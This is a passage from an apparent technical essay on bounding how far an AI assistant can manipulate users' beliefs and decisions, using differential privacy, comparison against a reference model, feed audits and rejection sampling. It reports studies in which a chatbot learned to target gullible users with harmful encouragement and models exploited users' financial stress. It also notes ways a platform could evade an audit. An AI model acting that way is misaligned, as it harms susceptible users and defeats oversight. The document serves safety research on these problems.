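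Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the highest average loss in a ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is at least the average loss in any minority group of share α, even if nobody knows who belongs to the group. The bound is tight when everyone within a group has the same loss, and becomes loose when a group that does well on average includes a small share of people with very high losses.

The running example shows how loose this bound can be. At α = 0.05, the radius is 361. A population consisting entirely of the susceptible 2% has a divergence of only 49, so it lies inside the ball and the bound is 0.40, the maximum influence. A smaller radius of 1/α − 1, or 19, is enough to cover every group of share α, because restricting the population to such a group makes no one more than 1/α times as common as before. This lowers the bound to 0.256. CVaR covers the same groups and gives a bound of 0.166.

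For groups of a given minimum size, CVaR gives a bound at least as tight as the ball's, because the ball contains every population that CVaR considers, plus others. The ball's main advantage is that it is easy to optimise in training. As a guarantee, it has the same drawback as CVaR, because both require knowing the influence on each person.

The same work raises a problem for any guarantee about groups, because users react to a system by staying or leaving. In simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started out equally large and well served. Small chance differences in accuracy drove some members of one group away, retraining then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared. Manipulation could instead keep the users it affects, since Sharma and colleagues found that users often rate potentially distorting conversations highly. Suppose 5% of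 a group is susceptible and the group's average is 0.0295. If all the susceptible members stay and 60% of the others leave, the average rises to 0.055 and exceeds a limit of 0.05, although the system's behaviour has not changed.

### Restricting the search to simple groups

If the worst-off group can be any set of badly affected cases, it can include errors in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues note that outliers, including ones planted by an adversary, can look just like a minority group. In a manipulation trial, such outliers might be participants who clicked at random.

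*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) considers only groups that a simple rule can describe, such as photographs with a water background. It does this by limiting how much information the rule may contain. Mislabelled photographs have no simple feature in common, so they cannot form a group. In tests with image classifiers, the method matched the accuracy of group DRO without information about which group each training example belonged to. In these tests, it was also less sensitive to wrong labels than methods that emphasise any case with a high loss.

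Restricting the search to simple groups excludes noise, such as mislabelled photographs in an image dataset. In a manipulation trial, it also excludes some people who are harmed, because susceptible users may have nothing obvious in common with each other. The restriction therefore suits a trial with unreliable answers, but it leaves out the people whom named groups are also most likely to miss.

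A worst-group limit should work better when the system targets particular users. An assistant can treat users differently only based on information it has, such as stored notes or what the user writes. The model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to pick out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement, so evaluators could also have used the cues it relied on to define a group. Evaluators can group participants by their first messages if participants write them before being assigned to the AI or the baseline. Later messages are unsuitable because the AI may already have influenced them. This approach can expose targeting, but it cannot identify people who write the same things as everyone else and receive the same replies but are more easily swayed.

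## Limiting how far the system can shift beliefs and decisions

A *relative-influence limit* can protect even susceptible users whom nobody can identify, because it doesn't depend on measuring people. It restricts the probabilities of the system's replies, and by elementary probability this limits the effect those replies can have on any reader. The limit takes its form from differential privacy. No reply may become more than e^ε times as likely as under a stated comparison, so a smaller ε means a stricter limit. The guarantee depends mostly on which comparison is used.

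### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) give the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman in a census. Suppose the data contain 523 women of that age, including Jessie. If the agency replaced her record with one for a 60-year-old man, the count would be 522. Someone who already knew everybody else's age could work out hers from the exact count. A differentially private agency adds random noise to the count, so it could publish 523, or any nearby number, with or without her record.

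The noise must be large enough that no result is much more likely in one case than in the other. For every possible set S of results, and every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record,

Pr[result in S with one dataset] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S with the other]

At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so no one can learn anything about the record from the results. The probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 1.65 at 0.5 and 2.72 at 1. The limit holds with the datasets in either order, so no result can become much more or much less likely.

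Differential privacy limits the ratio between probabilities because a limit on their difference would permit serious harm to a few people. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes an agency that picks one of its *n* records at random and publishes it. Changing one person's record alters the probability of any result by at most 1/*n*, which is tiny for a large dataset, yet the agency always exposes somebody. The ratio limit forbids this at every ε, since changing a record makes a previously impossible result possible. A limit on the difference has much the same defect as a limit on average influence.

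### Three comparisons

To apply the inequality to an AI system, we choose two situations to compare. They can differ in the facts, in the user's traits, or in which assistant is replying. Each choice gives a different guarantee, and each guarantee misses some kinds of manipulation. These gaps are easiest to see at ε = 0, the strictest possible limit.

| What differs | What the limit restricts | What still passes at ε = 0 |
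|---|---|---|
| The facts | Information about those facts | Saying the same thing whatever is true |
| The user's traits | Targeting | Treating everyone equally badly |
| The assistant (system or reference) | Departures from the reference | Copying the reference, including its faults |

Comparing users' traits is closest to the original privacy definition. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot whose notes described some users as gullible. For a chatbot like this, an evaluator could change "gullible" to "independent" in the notes, keep the conversation the same, and require every reply to have a similar probability with either word. At ε = 0.5, if an independent user would get a harmful reply 1% of the time, a gullible user could get it at most 1.65% of the time.

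The same rule would block useful tailoring. If a medicine is dangerous only in pregnancy, an assistant should warn pregnant users far more than 1.65 times as often as others. A developer could restrict the rule to certain traits, much as *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows for data in which only some entries need protection. But an assistant can use the same trait to help a user or to manipulate them. Being short of money is a good reason to recommend a refund over a voucher, but instructed models also exploited it in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The rule is also hard to define when users reveal a trait in their messages, because changing the trait then means rewriting the conversation.

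### A cap on information

When the two situations differ in the facts, the limit restricts how far a rational reader's beliefs can move. Suppose a user is unsure whether a medicine is poison. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence,

odds after the reply = odds before × Pr[reply if poison] / Pr[reply if safe]

The limit keeps the last ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so the odds can't rise or fall by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.5, a belief of 0.50 (odds of 1) can rise to odds of 1.65, which is a probability of 0.62. In general, a belief of *p* can rise to at most

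p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε)

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a reader who knows everything in the data except whether one particular person is included, differential privacy is equivalent to this bound together with its counterpart for falling beliefs. It also calculates the largest possible shift in probability, which at ε = 0.5 is 0.12, for someone who starts at 0.44. Keeping every Bayesian's belief within 0.05 of its starting point, the limit used in earlier examples, would require an ε of about 0.2.

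Such a limit makes an assistant nearly useless for the question it covers. At ε = 0.5, an assistant that is equally reliable whether the medicine is safe or poisonous can give the right answer at most 62% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it needs an ε of 2.9, which also allows it to move an undecided user to 95% confidence. For a rational user, the cap restricts accurate information as much as misleading information.

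Statistical agencies mostly avoid this problem because their useful answers depend on many people's records, while the limit applies to each record separately. Schmutte and Yoder (2022), in *Information Design for Differential Privacy*, give the example of a school district that wants to know how many children under four live in 100 households. If the district knew only the typical distribution of household sizes, its best guess would have an expected squared error of 15.3. If an agency publishes a count that satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1, this falls to 5.09 with the standard method of adding noise and to 3.78 with the best method they found. The district learns a good deal about the total but little about any one household. By contrast, when someone asks whether a medicine is poison, the limit applies to the very fact they want to know.

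The cap also fails to protect people who aren't good Bayesians. An assistant that always calls the medicine poison reveals nothing about the medicine and so meets the cap at ε = 0. A rational user who knew the assistant always said this would ignore it, but a credulous user would believe it.

### Movement from the prior, and distance between posteriors

A *prior* is a belief held before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the belief held afterwards. Kasiviswanathan and Smith use a medical study to show why privacy researchers stopped trying to limit the change from one to the other. An insurer that knows nothing about smoking and lung disease reads a study linking them and raises the premium of Alice, a smoker. The study sharply changes the insurer's beliefs about Alice, and would have changed them in the same way if she had never taken part. A limit on how far beliefs can move from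 the prior would therefore rule out publishing the study. Dwork and Naor pointed out that no study that reveals anything substantial can meet such a limit for every possible prior.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith instead compare the insurer's posterior after seeing the published result with the posterior it would have reached from the same result if the researchers had replaced Alice's data with a default entry. The insurer may learn any amount about smoking, as long as Alice's own data make little difference to its conclusions. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that under ε-differential privacy, the probabilities the two posteriors assign to any statement differ by at most e^ε − 1, whatever the insurer believed beforehand. At ε = 0.1, the gap is at most about 0.105. In a partial converse, for ε up to 0.45, keeping the two posteriors within ε/2 of each other implies 3ε-differential privacy.

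To apply this approach to manipulation, we replace the study without Alice with a reference assistant. Suppose that, whatever the facts are, the system's probability of giving any particular reply is within a factor of e^ε of the reference's probability of giving it. A rational user who knows how both assistants behave will then draw similar conclusions from the same reply, whichever assistant wrote it. The user's posterior odds in the two cases can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε), because the system might be e^ε times as likely as the reference to give a reply when the medicine is safe, and only e^(-ε) times as likely when it is poison.

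At ε = 0.5 that factor is 2.72. If the reference's reply would raise a user's belief that the medicine is safe from 0.50 to 0.95, the system's reply must leave that belief between 0.87 and 0.98. The belief can then move far from the prior, as it should if the medicine is safe, while staying fairly close to what a trusted assistant would have produced. A limit on movement from the prior at the same ε would have stopped the belief at 0.62.

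### From replies to decisions

The comparison with a reference also limits decisions, and this requires no theory of how people form beliefs. Let P(r) be the probability that the system gives reply r, Q(r) the probability that the reference gives it, and d(r) the probability that a particular user makes a harmful decision after reading it. If P(r) is never more than e^ε times Q(r), then

Pr[decision with the system] = Σ P(r) d(r) ≤ e^ε × Σ Q(r) d(r) = e^ε × Pr[decision with the reference]

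The argument works for any values of d(r), whether the user is rational, credulous or contrary. The bound therefore covers the most susceptible users without anyone having to identify them or include them in a trial. "Decision" can mean any outcome that depends on the reply, such as buying a product, stopping a treatment or ending up with a belief above 0.70.

The closest published result to this one concerns copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. If no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, the same limit holds for any event defined by the outputs, such as copying a large part of the work. Replacing "the output copies the work" with "the output leads this user to a harmful decision" gives the bound above. They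 measure the limit *k* in bits, so ε = 0.5 corresponds to *k* = 0.72. Unlike differential privacy, their limit concerns only what the model produces. A model that had memorised the work could meet it by never reproducing the work, and a model capable of skilful manipulation could meet the corresponding limit by not manipulating anyone.

A one-sided limit, which only stops replies from becoming too likely, would let a 50% chance of a harmful decision rise to 82% at ε = 0.5. A two-sided limit also stops the chance of *avoiding* the decision from falling by more than a factor of e^ε. For a user whose chance under the reference is *q*, the chance with the system is then at most the smaller of

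e^ε q and 1 − e^−ε(1 − q)

| Chance with the reference | Highest chance at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.5 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 96.3% |

The ratio limit is most useful for rare harms. At ε = 0.5, it lets no one's chance of harm rise by more than 24 percentage points. A simple cap of 24 points would let a 2% chance rise to 26%, while the ratio limit lets it rise only to 3.3%.

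People already at risk get the weakest absolute protection. Among 1,000 users who would each have a 2% chance of making the harmful decision, the system can cause at most 13 extra harmful decisions on average. Among 1,000 users with a 50% chance, it can cause up to 197. The permitted increase is largest for users with a 38% chance and shrinks above that, because less room for harm remains. Kazan and colleagues report a similar objection from critics of differential privacy, who argue that people care much more about a small increase in an already high risk than about a large relative increase in a tiny one. Keeping the increase below 5 percentage points for everyone requires an ε of about 0.1.

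This guarantee is demanding, because a limit of 5 points for every conceivable user is the kind of limit that forced a system to print its baseline card almost every time. A relative-influence limit with a small ε is at least as strict, and it allows informative replies only if the reference gives them. At ε = 0.5, the system's distribution of replies must still overlap with the reference's by about 76% or more. The system can give the reference's better replies more often, but it can hardly ever give a reply that the reference would almost never give, even if that reply would be better.

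The limit also allows any faults the reference has. Vyas and colleagues note that if a user pastes in a copyrighted text and asks for a copy, even the safe model will supply one, so their condition holds but doesn't prevent the copying. They consider this reasonable, since a word processor would do the same. It is more worrying with manipulation, because if the reference assistant encourages someone's delusion 80% of the time, the limit allows the system to do so at least as often.

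The argument assumes that the user would respond to a reply the same way whichever assistant wrote it. This could fail if people trust one brand more than the other, or if the system speaks in a warm voice and the reference only displays text. A "reply" therefore has to include everything about it that the user perceives. The bound covers only one reply, given the conversation so far, and the permitted factor can grow as the conversation continues.

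A developer without one fully trusted reference model could use several models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine *k* models so that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average chance among the *s* safest. Suppose three of five models each give a harmful reply to some question 0.1% of the time, while the other two always give one. With *s* = 3 and *R* = 10, the combined system gives a harmful reply at most 1% of the time. The developer doesn't need to know which models are safe or define "unsafe", because the bound holds for every possible set of outputs, including the set that would lead a particular user to a harmful decision.

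This limit is one-sided, and Kalai and colleagues count declining to answer as safe. Treating it as safe suits their main concerns, such as hidden flaws in code, better than it suits a user in crisis, whom silence might harm. Even harmless language models may overlap so little that the system often declines. Kalai and colleagues also say that the framework leaves out harms that arise over several interactions.

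### A persuader under a limit

The bounds so far describe the worst that could happen. Economists have studied what a persuader would do when the audience is rational. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor must report the results of the investigation honestly but may choose which investigation to run.

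If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

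Pan and colleagues add a differential privacy limit to this kind of problem, which here means a cap on information about guilt. Their formulas, applied to the prosecutor, work as follows at ε = 1. The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, or 0.43. A report can lower them to 0.16, a probability of 0.136, or raise them as far as 1.16, more than the odds of 1 that a conviction requires. The prosecutor's best plan uses one report that leaves the judge at 0.136 and another that leaves her at exactly 0.5. Her beliefs must average 0.3 across all defendants, so the share who receive the incriminating report is

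(0.3 − 0.136) / (0.5 − 0.136) = 45%

The prosecutor can reach odds of 1 only if e^ε is at least 7/3, which requires an ε of at least about 0.85. Below that, no investigation can lead to a conviction. The last column of the table shows how often the judge could reach the right verdict under the same limit if somebody designed the investigation entirely for her benefit.

| Limit | Most convictions the prosecutor can get | Most verdicts the judge can get right |
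|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| ε = 2 | 55% | 88% |
| ε = 1 | 45% | 73% |
| Just above 0.85 | 42% | 70% |
| ε = 0.5 | 0% | 70% |

A judge who acquitted everyone would be right 70% of the time. A cap strict enough to stop the prosecutor therefore also makes honest investigation useless to the judge. At ε = 1, the prosecutor still gets three quarters of the convictions possible without a limit, while an honest investigator could help the judge only slightly.

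The cap also protects people poorly if they are already close to acting. At ε = 0.5, it completely protects the judge who starts with a 0.30 probability of guilt. If the judge started at 0.45, the prosecutor could still get convictions 70% of the time, compared with 90% without a cap.

Limiting the system relative to a reference works much better in this example. Suppose a reference investigator has a 1% error rate for both guilty and innocent defendants. Under a limit of ε = 0.5 relative to this investigator, the prosecutor can incriminate at most 1.65% of innocent defendants. Wrongful convictions then make up at most 1.2% of all cases, compared with 30% when the prosecutor is free to choose, and the judge still convicts nearly all the guilty. The 1.2% limit holds even for a credulous judge who convicts after every incriminating report. Under a cap on information, the prosecutor could get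 that judge to convict every defendant by incriminating them all.

### Relaxed limits

A strict ratio limit forbids the system from ever giving a reply that the reference would never give, however rarely the system does so. Privacy researchers often use a relaxed version, *(ε, δ)-differential privacy*, which adds a small allowance δ:

Pr[result in S with one dataset] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S with the other] + δ

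Pan and colleagues show that a small δ can greatly help a persuader. In their example, an auctioneer wants an advertiser to buy space on a web page. The advertiser buys if the visitor is at least 50% likely to be a target customer, and initially estimates the chance at just below 47.5%. With no limit, the auctioneer can make the sale 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the advertiser never buys, because no message can raise the estimate to 50%. With ε = 0.095 and δ = 0.01, the auctioneer makes the sale 54% of the time, even though ε is slightly stricter.

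They also prove that such gaps occur for any threshold at which the audience acts. If δ is at most 0.01 and the auctioneer may choose nothing but the messages, some prior always exists at which the persuader does much better under a looser regime:

| Regimes compared | Range of ε | Gap in the persuader's success rate, for some prior |
|---|---|---|
| No limit and strict limit | Up to 1 | At least 37 points |
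| No limit and relaxed limit | Up to 0.5 | At least 47 points |
| Relaxed limit and strict limit with nearly the same ε | 0.01 to 1 | At least 25 points |

These results use priors chosen to make the gap large, and the advertising example is almost exactly at the point where persuasion becomes possible. Raising the strict limit from 0.1 to 0.101, with no δ, would let the auctioneer succeed about 50% of the time. Further from that point, δ matters much less. At ε = 0.5, a δ of 0.01 would let the prosecutor convict only about 2% of defendants instead of none. The relaxation therefore mainly endangers people who are almost ready to act, and any large population of users probably includes some.

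For rare harms, δ can matter more than ε. If a decision has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, a strict limit at ε = 0.5 keeps that chance below two in a million, but a δ of 0.01 allows it to reach 1%. Kazan and colleagues warn against reading δ as the probability that the strict guarantee fails. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0000001, they could guarantee only with a probability of at least 99% that a belief of 50% would stay between about 48% and 52%.

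A different relaxation limits the average of the logarithm of P(r)/Q(r) over the system's replies, known as the *KL divergence*, instead of the maximum. This lets rare replies become far more common. If the reference gives a dangerous reply once in a million times, the system gives it 1% of the time, and the two otherwise behave alike, the divergence is only 0.08 even though the system is 10,000 times as likely to give that reply.

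*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses this average to keep a powerful language model close to one trained only on openly licensed text. The paper tests allowances of 0.1 to 20 per token (a word or part of a word) for up to 200 tokens, so even the tightest setting allows a total of 20 for a full-length reply. A strict limit of ε = 20 would let a reply become 485 million times as likely. The paper also tests a version that limits the maximum ratio, which produced more fluent but less factually accurate text for the same reduction in copying.

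Loose limits can still be useful for copyright, because a model that has never seen a novel has almost no chance of reproducing a long passage from it, and even a very large multiple of that chance may be tiny. Harmful advice, however, can be as short as "stop taking it", and a reference assistant might say that by mistake once in 1,000 replies. Keeping the chance below 1% would then require an ε of at most 2.3 for the whole reply.

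## Testing and enforcing closeness to a reference

A relative-influence limit restricts the system's replies, so evaluators can check compliance without measuring anyone's beliefs. They can sample replies and test whether the system stays close to the reference, or the developer can build the system so that it must stay close. The most similar published audits are of social media feeds, not chatbots.

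### Auditing a social media feed

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) describes an audit for rules of the form "the filter should behave similarly for these two users". Such a rule might forbid a platform from choosing advertisements by sexual orientation. The auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in that respect, runs the platform's filter on both and compares the two feeds. The auditor doesn't need real users or knowledge of how the filter works.

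Cen and Shah count two feeds as similar if they would lead to similar decisions, a criterion they call *decision robustness*. Suppose two identical people each see one of the feeds and then face the same choices, such as whether to get vaccinated. The filter is decision-robust if, whatever the choices, nobody could confidently tell from the two people's decisions that the feeds came from different inputs.

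The test treats a feed as *m* items drawn independently from a probability distribution with unknown parameters, such as the average stance on vaccines. The auditor estimates the parameters separately from each feed, giving θ₁ and θ₂, and fails the filter if

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ I(θ₁) (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) × χ²_r(1 − f)

Here *I* is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one item reveals the parameters, and *r* is the number of parameters. The false-alarm rate *f* is the chance of failing a filter that treats both users alike. The right side comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how far apart the two estimates tend to be by chance alone.

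If the only parameter is the average of a score with known standard deviation σ, the Fisher information is 1/σ². For feeds of 30 items and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter fails the test if the two feeds' averages differ by more than about 0.51σ.

The audit covers users the auditor has never met because a filter can affect decisions only through the feed, so decisions can't contain more evidence about the filter's inputs than the feeds do. If the best possible test can't distinguish the feeds, no test can distinguish the resulting decisions, however credulous the users are. Cen and Shah also interpret the estimator in their test as a hypothetical "most gullible user", who learns as much as possible from every item. A stubborn or sceptical person would learn less.

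These results rely on the strong assumptions that the items are independent and that the auditor chooses a suitable family of distributions. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only as the feed becomes very long. Even then, Cen and Shah prove that the test is the most powerful only when there is a single parameter, and only among *unbiased* tests, which are at least as likely to flag a real difference as to raise a false alarm.

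Passing the audit is also weak evidence of safety, because *f* limits false alarms, not missed violations. If the true averages differ by 0.51σ, exactly the threshold, the filter passes about half the time. Yet a user who stops a treatment whenever the average of the 30 items is above the midpoint between the two true averages would stop 8% of the time with one feed and 92% with the other. Decision robustness allows this because a single decision from each of two people can't prove that their feeds differed. Under a relative-influence limit of ε = 0.5, a user who stops 8% of the time with one feed could stop at most 14% of the time with the other.

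More varied content makes the audit easier to pass because it lowers the Fisher information. In the one-parameter example, doubling σ doubles the permitted difference between the averages. Cen and Shah consider this an advantage because a platform can comply by mixing viewpoints, under some conditions without losing revenue. But more varied content can also pass with a larger slant.

Cen and Shah test each pair of users separately, because a test of average behaviour can work well for most people and badly for a minority. They also warn that a platform could describe its content in a way that makes the test ineffective. For example, if the platform records each item's topic but not its tone, the test can't detect that one user's feed is more frightening than another's.

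### A baseline that users choose

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) adapted the audit to compare a filtered feed with a *baseline feed* for the same user, such as posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The baseline feed plays the same role as a reference assistant. They chose it partly because US law makes it difficult for the government to decide which content is acceptable. With this baseline, users decide by choosing whom to follow.

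The filter may still reproduce any flaws in the baseline. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if someone follows accounts that promote conspiracy theories, the audit won't stop the platform from showing that person more of them. They recommend combining the audit with other rules.

Testing more users also makes each test more lenient. To limit false alarms across *n* hypothetical users, the audit sets the false-alarm rate for each at no more than 1/*n*. In the one-parameter example, a filter tested on 20 users fails if the averages differ by more than 0.51σ for any of them. With 1,000 users, the threshold rises to 0.85σ. An auditor who tests many kinds of user to include rare, susceptible ones can therefore detect only larger differences, unless the feeds are longer.

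Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object to designing an audit around the most gullible user, because such a user may be unrealistically gullible and cause constant false alarms, and the audit could prevent other users from gradually changing their minds. They instead add up the differences between filtered and reference feeds across users, and allow each feed to depend on earlier ones. They point out that an audit of a single moment lets an uncooperative platform comply only while it is being tested.

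Their test has two thresholds. With a chosen level of confidence, it passes a platform whose total difference is below the lower threshold and fails one whose total is above the upper threshold. Passing is therefore evidence that the total is small, which a limit on false alarms alone would not provide. But a total across users, like an average, doesn't show whether the difference is concentrated on a few of them.

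### Measuring the ratio in a language model

Auditors of a social media feed have to assume a family of distributions. With a language model they can calculate the probabilities directly. The model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a reply *r* made up of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the log ratio between the system P and the reference Q is

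log [P(r)/Q(r)] = Σ { log P(r_t | earlier text) − log Q(r_t | earlier text) }

Anyone with access to both models can compute this exactly for any sampled reply. The calculation must use the same instructions and sampling settings as the released product.

One practical obstacle is that models often divide text into tokens differently. He and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter reference model to share Llama 3.1's vocabulary. For other pairs of models, they compared probabilities byte by byte.

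Hidden reasoning also makes a reply's probability impractical to compute, because a model can reach the same reply through too many different chains of reasoning to add up. Vyas and colleagues faced a similar problem with image generators, which produce an image through a long series of random steps. They compared the probabilities of the whole series, since a limit that holds for every series also holds for the final image. Evaluators could likewise compare the probabilities of the reasoning and reply together, if the reference reasons in the same format.

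To test a limit of ε, evaluators could draw 10,000 conversations at random from real use and sample one reply from the system in each. If no ratio exceeds e^ε, the binomial bound used earlier gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of replies exceed it. For any set S of replies, averaged over conversations, it follows that

Pr[reply in S with the system] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reply in S with the reference] + 0.0003

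This holds because replies within the limit contribute at most the first term, and the remaining replies have a total probability of at most 0.0003. It is a relaxed limit with δ = 0.0003.

Unlike a trial, this test exposes no one to the system's replies, so evaluators can, with permission, use conversations from people whom a trial would exclude for their own protection.

However, the 0.03% is an average over the sampled conversations, and the failures may be concentrated among susceptible users. The system could exceed the limit in 9% of its replies to these users if they account for one conversation in 300, or in 90% if they account for one in 3,000. Evaluators can sample more conversations from users they know to be vulnerable, but that doesn't help users whose vulnerability nobody has noticed.

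Sampling from the system also reveals only the replies it gives too often. To find warnings it has almost stopped giving, evaluators need to sample from the reference as well and look for replies the system is much less likely to give.

Ordinary models would probably fail the test on long replies, because small differences at each token add up. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter language models on separate parts of the same dataset, then combined them into one that stays close to both. The bound on how far the combined model could differ from either averaged 0.228 bits per token. Over 200 tokens, that allows about 46 bits, or a factor of roughly 50 trillion in probability, while a limit of ε = 0.5 allows only 0.72 bits for the entire reply.

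### Accepting a reply or falling back on the reference

A developer can instead enforce the limit each time the system replies:

1. Sample a reply *r* from the system.
2. Send it with probability min(1, c × Q(r)/P(r)), where *c* is a constant chosen in advance.
3. Otherwise, discard it and send a new reply from the reference.

With this procedure, no reply is ever more than *c* + 1 times as likely as under the reference. The proof is short. A particular reply *r* can reach the user in two ways. The system may produce it and the procedure accept it, which has probability

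P(r) × min(1, c × Q(r)/P(r)) = min(P(r), c × Q(r)) ≤ c × Q(r)

The procedure may instead reject the system's output, and the reference may then produce *r*. This has probability (1 − A) × Q(r), where A is the overall probability of acceptance, so it is at most Q(r). The probabilities of these two cases add up to at most (c + 1) × Q(r).

The argument applies rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, and is not a published theorem about manipulation. It establishes a one-sided relative-influence limit with e^ε = *c* + 1. By the decision bound in the previous section, any user's chance of making a harmful decision after that reply is therefore at most *c* + 1 times what it would be with the reference.

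The proof assumes nothing about the system, so the limit holds even for a model trained to manipulate. It also holds in every conversation, including those with susceptible users, whereas testing a sample of conversations bounds only the average failure rate. The limit holds only if the calculated probabilities match those the models actually use.

For example, suppose a user asks about a medicine they need, and the system has learned to tell people to stop taking it:

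| Reply | System | Reference | Sent with c = 1 | Sent with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop taking it" | 40% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.54% |
| "Keep taking it" | 20% | 29.9% | 31.9% | 31.8% |
| "Ask your doctor" | 40% | 70% | 67.9% | 67.7% |

With *c* = 1, the procedure accepts 60% of the system's replies but almost never the harmful one.

The limit is one-sided, so if *c* is 1 or more, a useful warning could become much rarer than under the reference. A small enough *c* also prevents this. The procedure can accept at most a share *c* of the system's replies, so at least 1 − *c* of the replies sent come from the reference, and every reply remains at least 1 − *c* times as likely as under the reference. Setting *c* = 1 − e^(−ε) therefore gives a two-sided limit of ε. For ε = 0.5, *c* is 0.39, and the user gets the system's own reply at most 39% of the time.

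### Why copyright research can use a looser method

The accept-or-fall-back procedure closely resembles a method from copyright research. Vyas and colleagues define *near access-freeness* as the condition that no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under a model that never had access to the copyrighted work. One of their algorithms accepts an output with probability min(1, 2^k × Q(r)/P(r)), as in step 2 with *c* = 2^k. After a rejection, however, it keeps sampling from the original model until it accepts an output.

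With resampling, the guarantee weakens as the acceptance probability A falls, because an output can become up to 2^k/A times as likely as under the reference. Suppose a system gives a harmful reply 99.9% of the time and a harmless one 0.1% of the time, while the reference does the reverse. With *k* = 0, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of yielding an accepted harmful reply and the same chance of yielding an accepted harmless one, so half of the replies the algorithm sends are harmful. Using the reference's reply after a rejection, instead of resampling, would reduce that to 0.2%. Resampling therefore offers little protection against a system that manipulates people most of the time.

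This matters less for copyright, where very loose limits can work. In one experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained an image generator on a dataset containing many copies of two images that stood in for copyrighted works. They set *k* to 500 and rejected 3.5% of the generator's images. None of 2,000 images from the resulting model copied either work. A factor of 2^500 can be strict enough because they estimate that a model would have only about a 2^(−7680) chance of generating a particular image by accident.

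Near access-freeness has limits even for copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the condition and still let users extract training data word for word. The condition does not protect against a series of prompts, or against a prompt that depends on the copyrighted work, even if the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. The second gap resembles the earlier problem of a reference that encourages a particular user's delusion.

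### Penalties used in training

Developers often keep a chatbot close to an earlier version of itself while training it on human ratings. A common approach is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(P‖Q)

where Q is the earlier version and KL is the average log ratio over the system's replies. The constant β sets how heavily training penalises departures from Q. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, list such penalties among many methods that try to control risk by limiting how far a new policy can move from a safe one. They note that a cap on the ratio also caps the KL divergence. As explained earlier, the reverse is not true.

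The penalty discourages departures from the reference but does not forbid them. By a standard result, the ideal outcome of this training makes P(r) proportional to Q(r) × e^(reward/β). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a top-reward reply over a zero-reward reply by e^10, or about 22,000. Training can therefore still favour manipulation if users reward it, as the gameable users did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Guaranteeing that P(r)/Q(r) is at most e^0.5 would require a β of 2, which leaves little room for training to change the model.

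Averaging over conversations weakens the penalty further. Suppose a system matches the reference in 98% of conversations, and in the other 2% always gives a harmful reply that the reference gives 0.67% of the time. The KL divergence is 5 in those conversations but averages only 0.1 across all conversations. A strict limit of ε = 0.1 in every conversation would allow the harmful reply at most 0.74% of the time.

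Prinster and colleagues replace the penalty with a cap on the ratio and choose the cap from data. They record how often the reference causes some measurable harm, then estimate how often a system with a looser cap would cause it by giving more weight to the replies that this system would produce more often. Starting from the tightest cap, they loosen it until a cautious version of the estimate reaches the highest acceptable rate of harm. The developer can then specify that rate instead of guessing a suitable ε.

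The method assumes that the reference already meets the target, and its guarantee depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one data point were different. Prinster and colleagues state that the method controls risk only on average over contexts, which makes it less informative about any individual case. It could therefore meet a target on average across all users while severely harming a few of them.

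### The cost in usefulness

The ratio limit blocks improvements as well as manipulation. Suppose the reference gives the correct diagnosis 5% of the time and the system gives it 90% of the time. With *c* = 1, the user gets the correct diagnosis at most 10% of the time. The limit also counts differences in wording. If a reply is 46 bits more probable under the system than under the reference, the procedure will almost certainly reject it, even if the reference would have given the same advice in different words.

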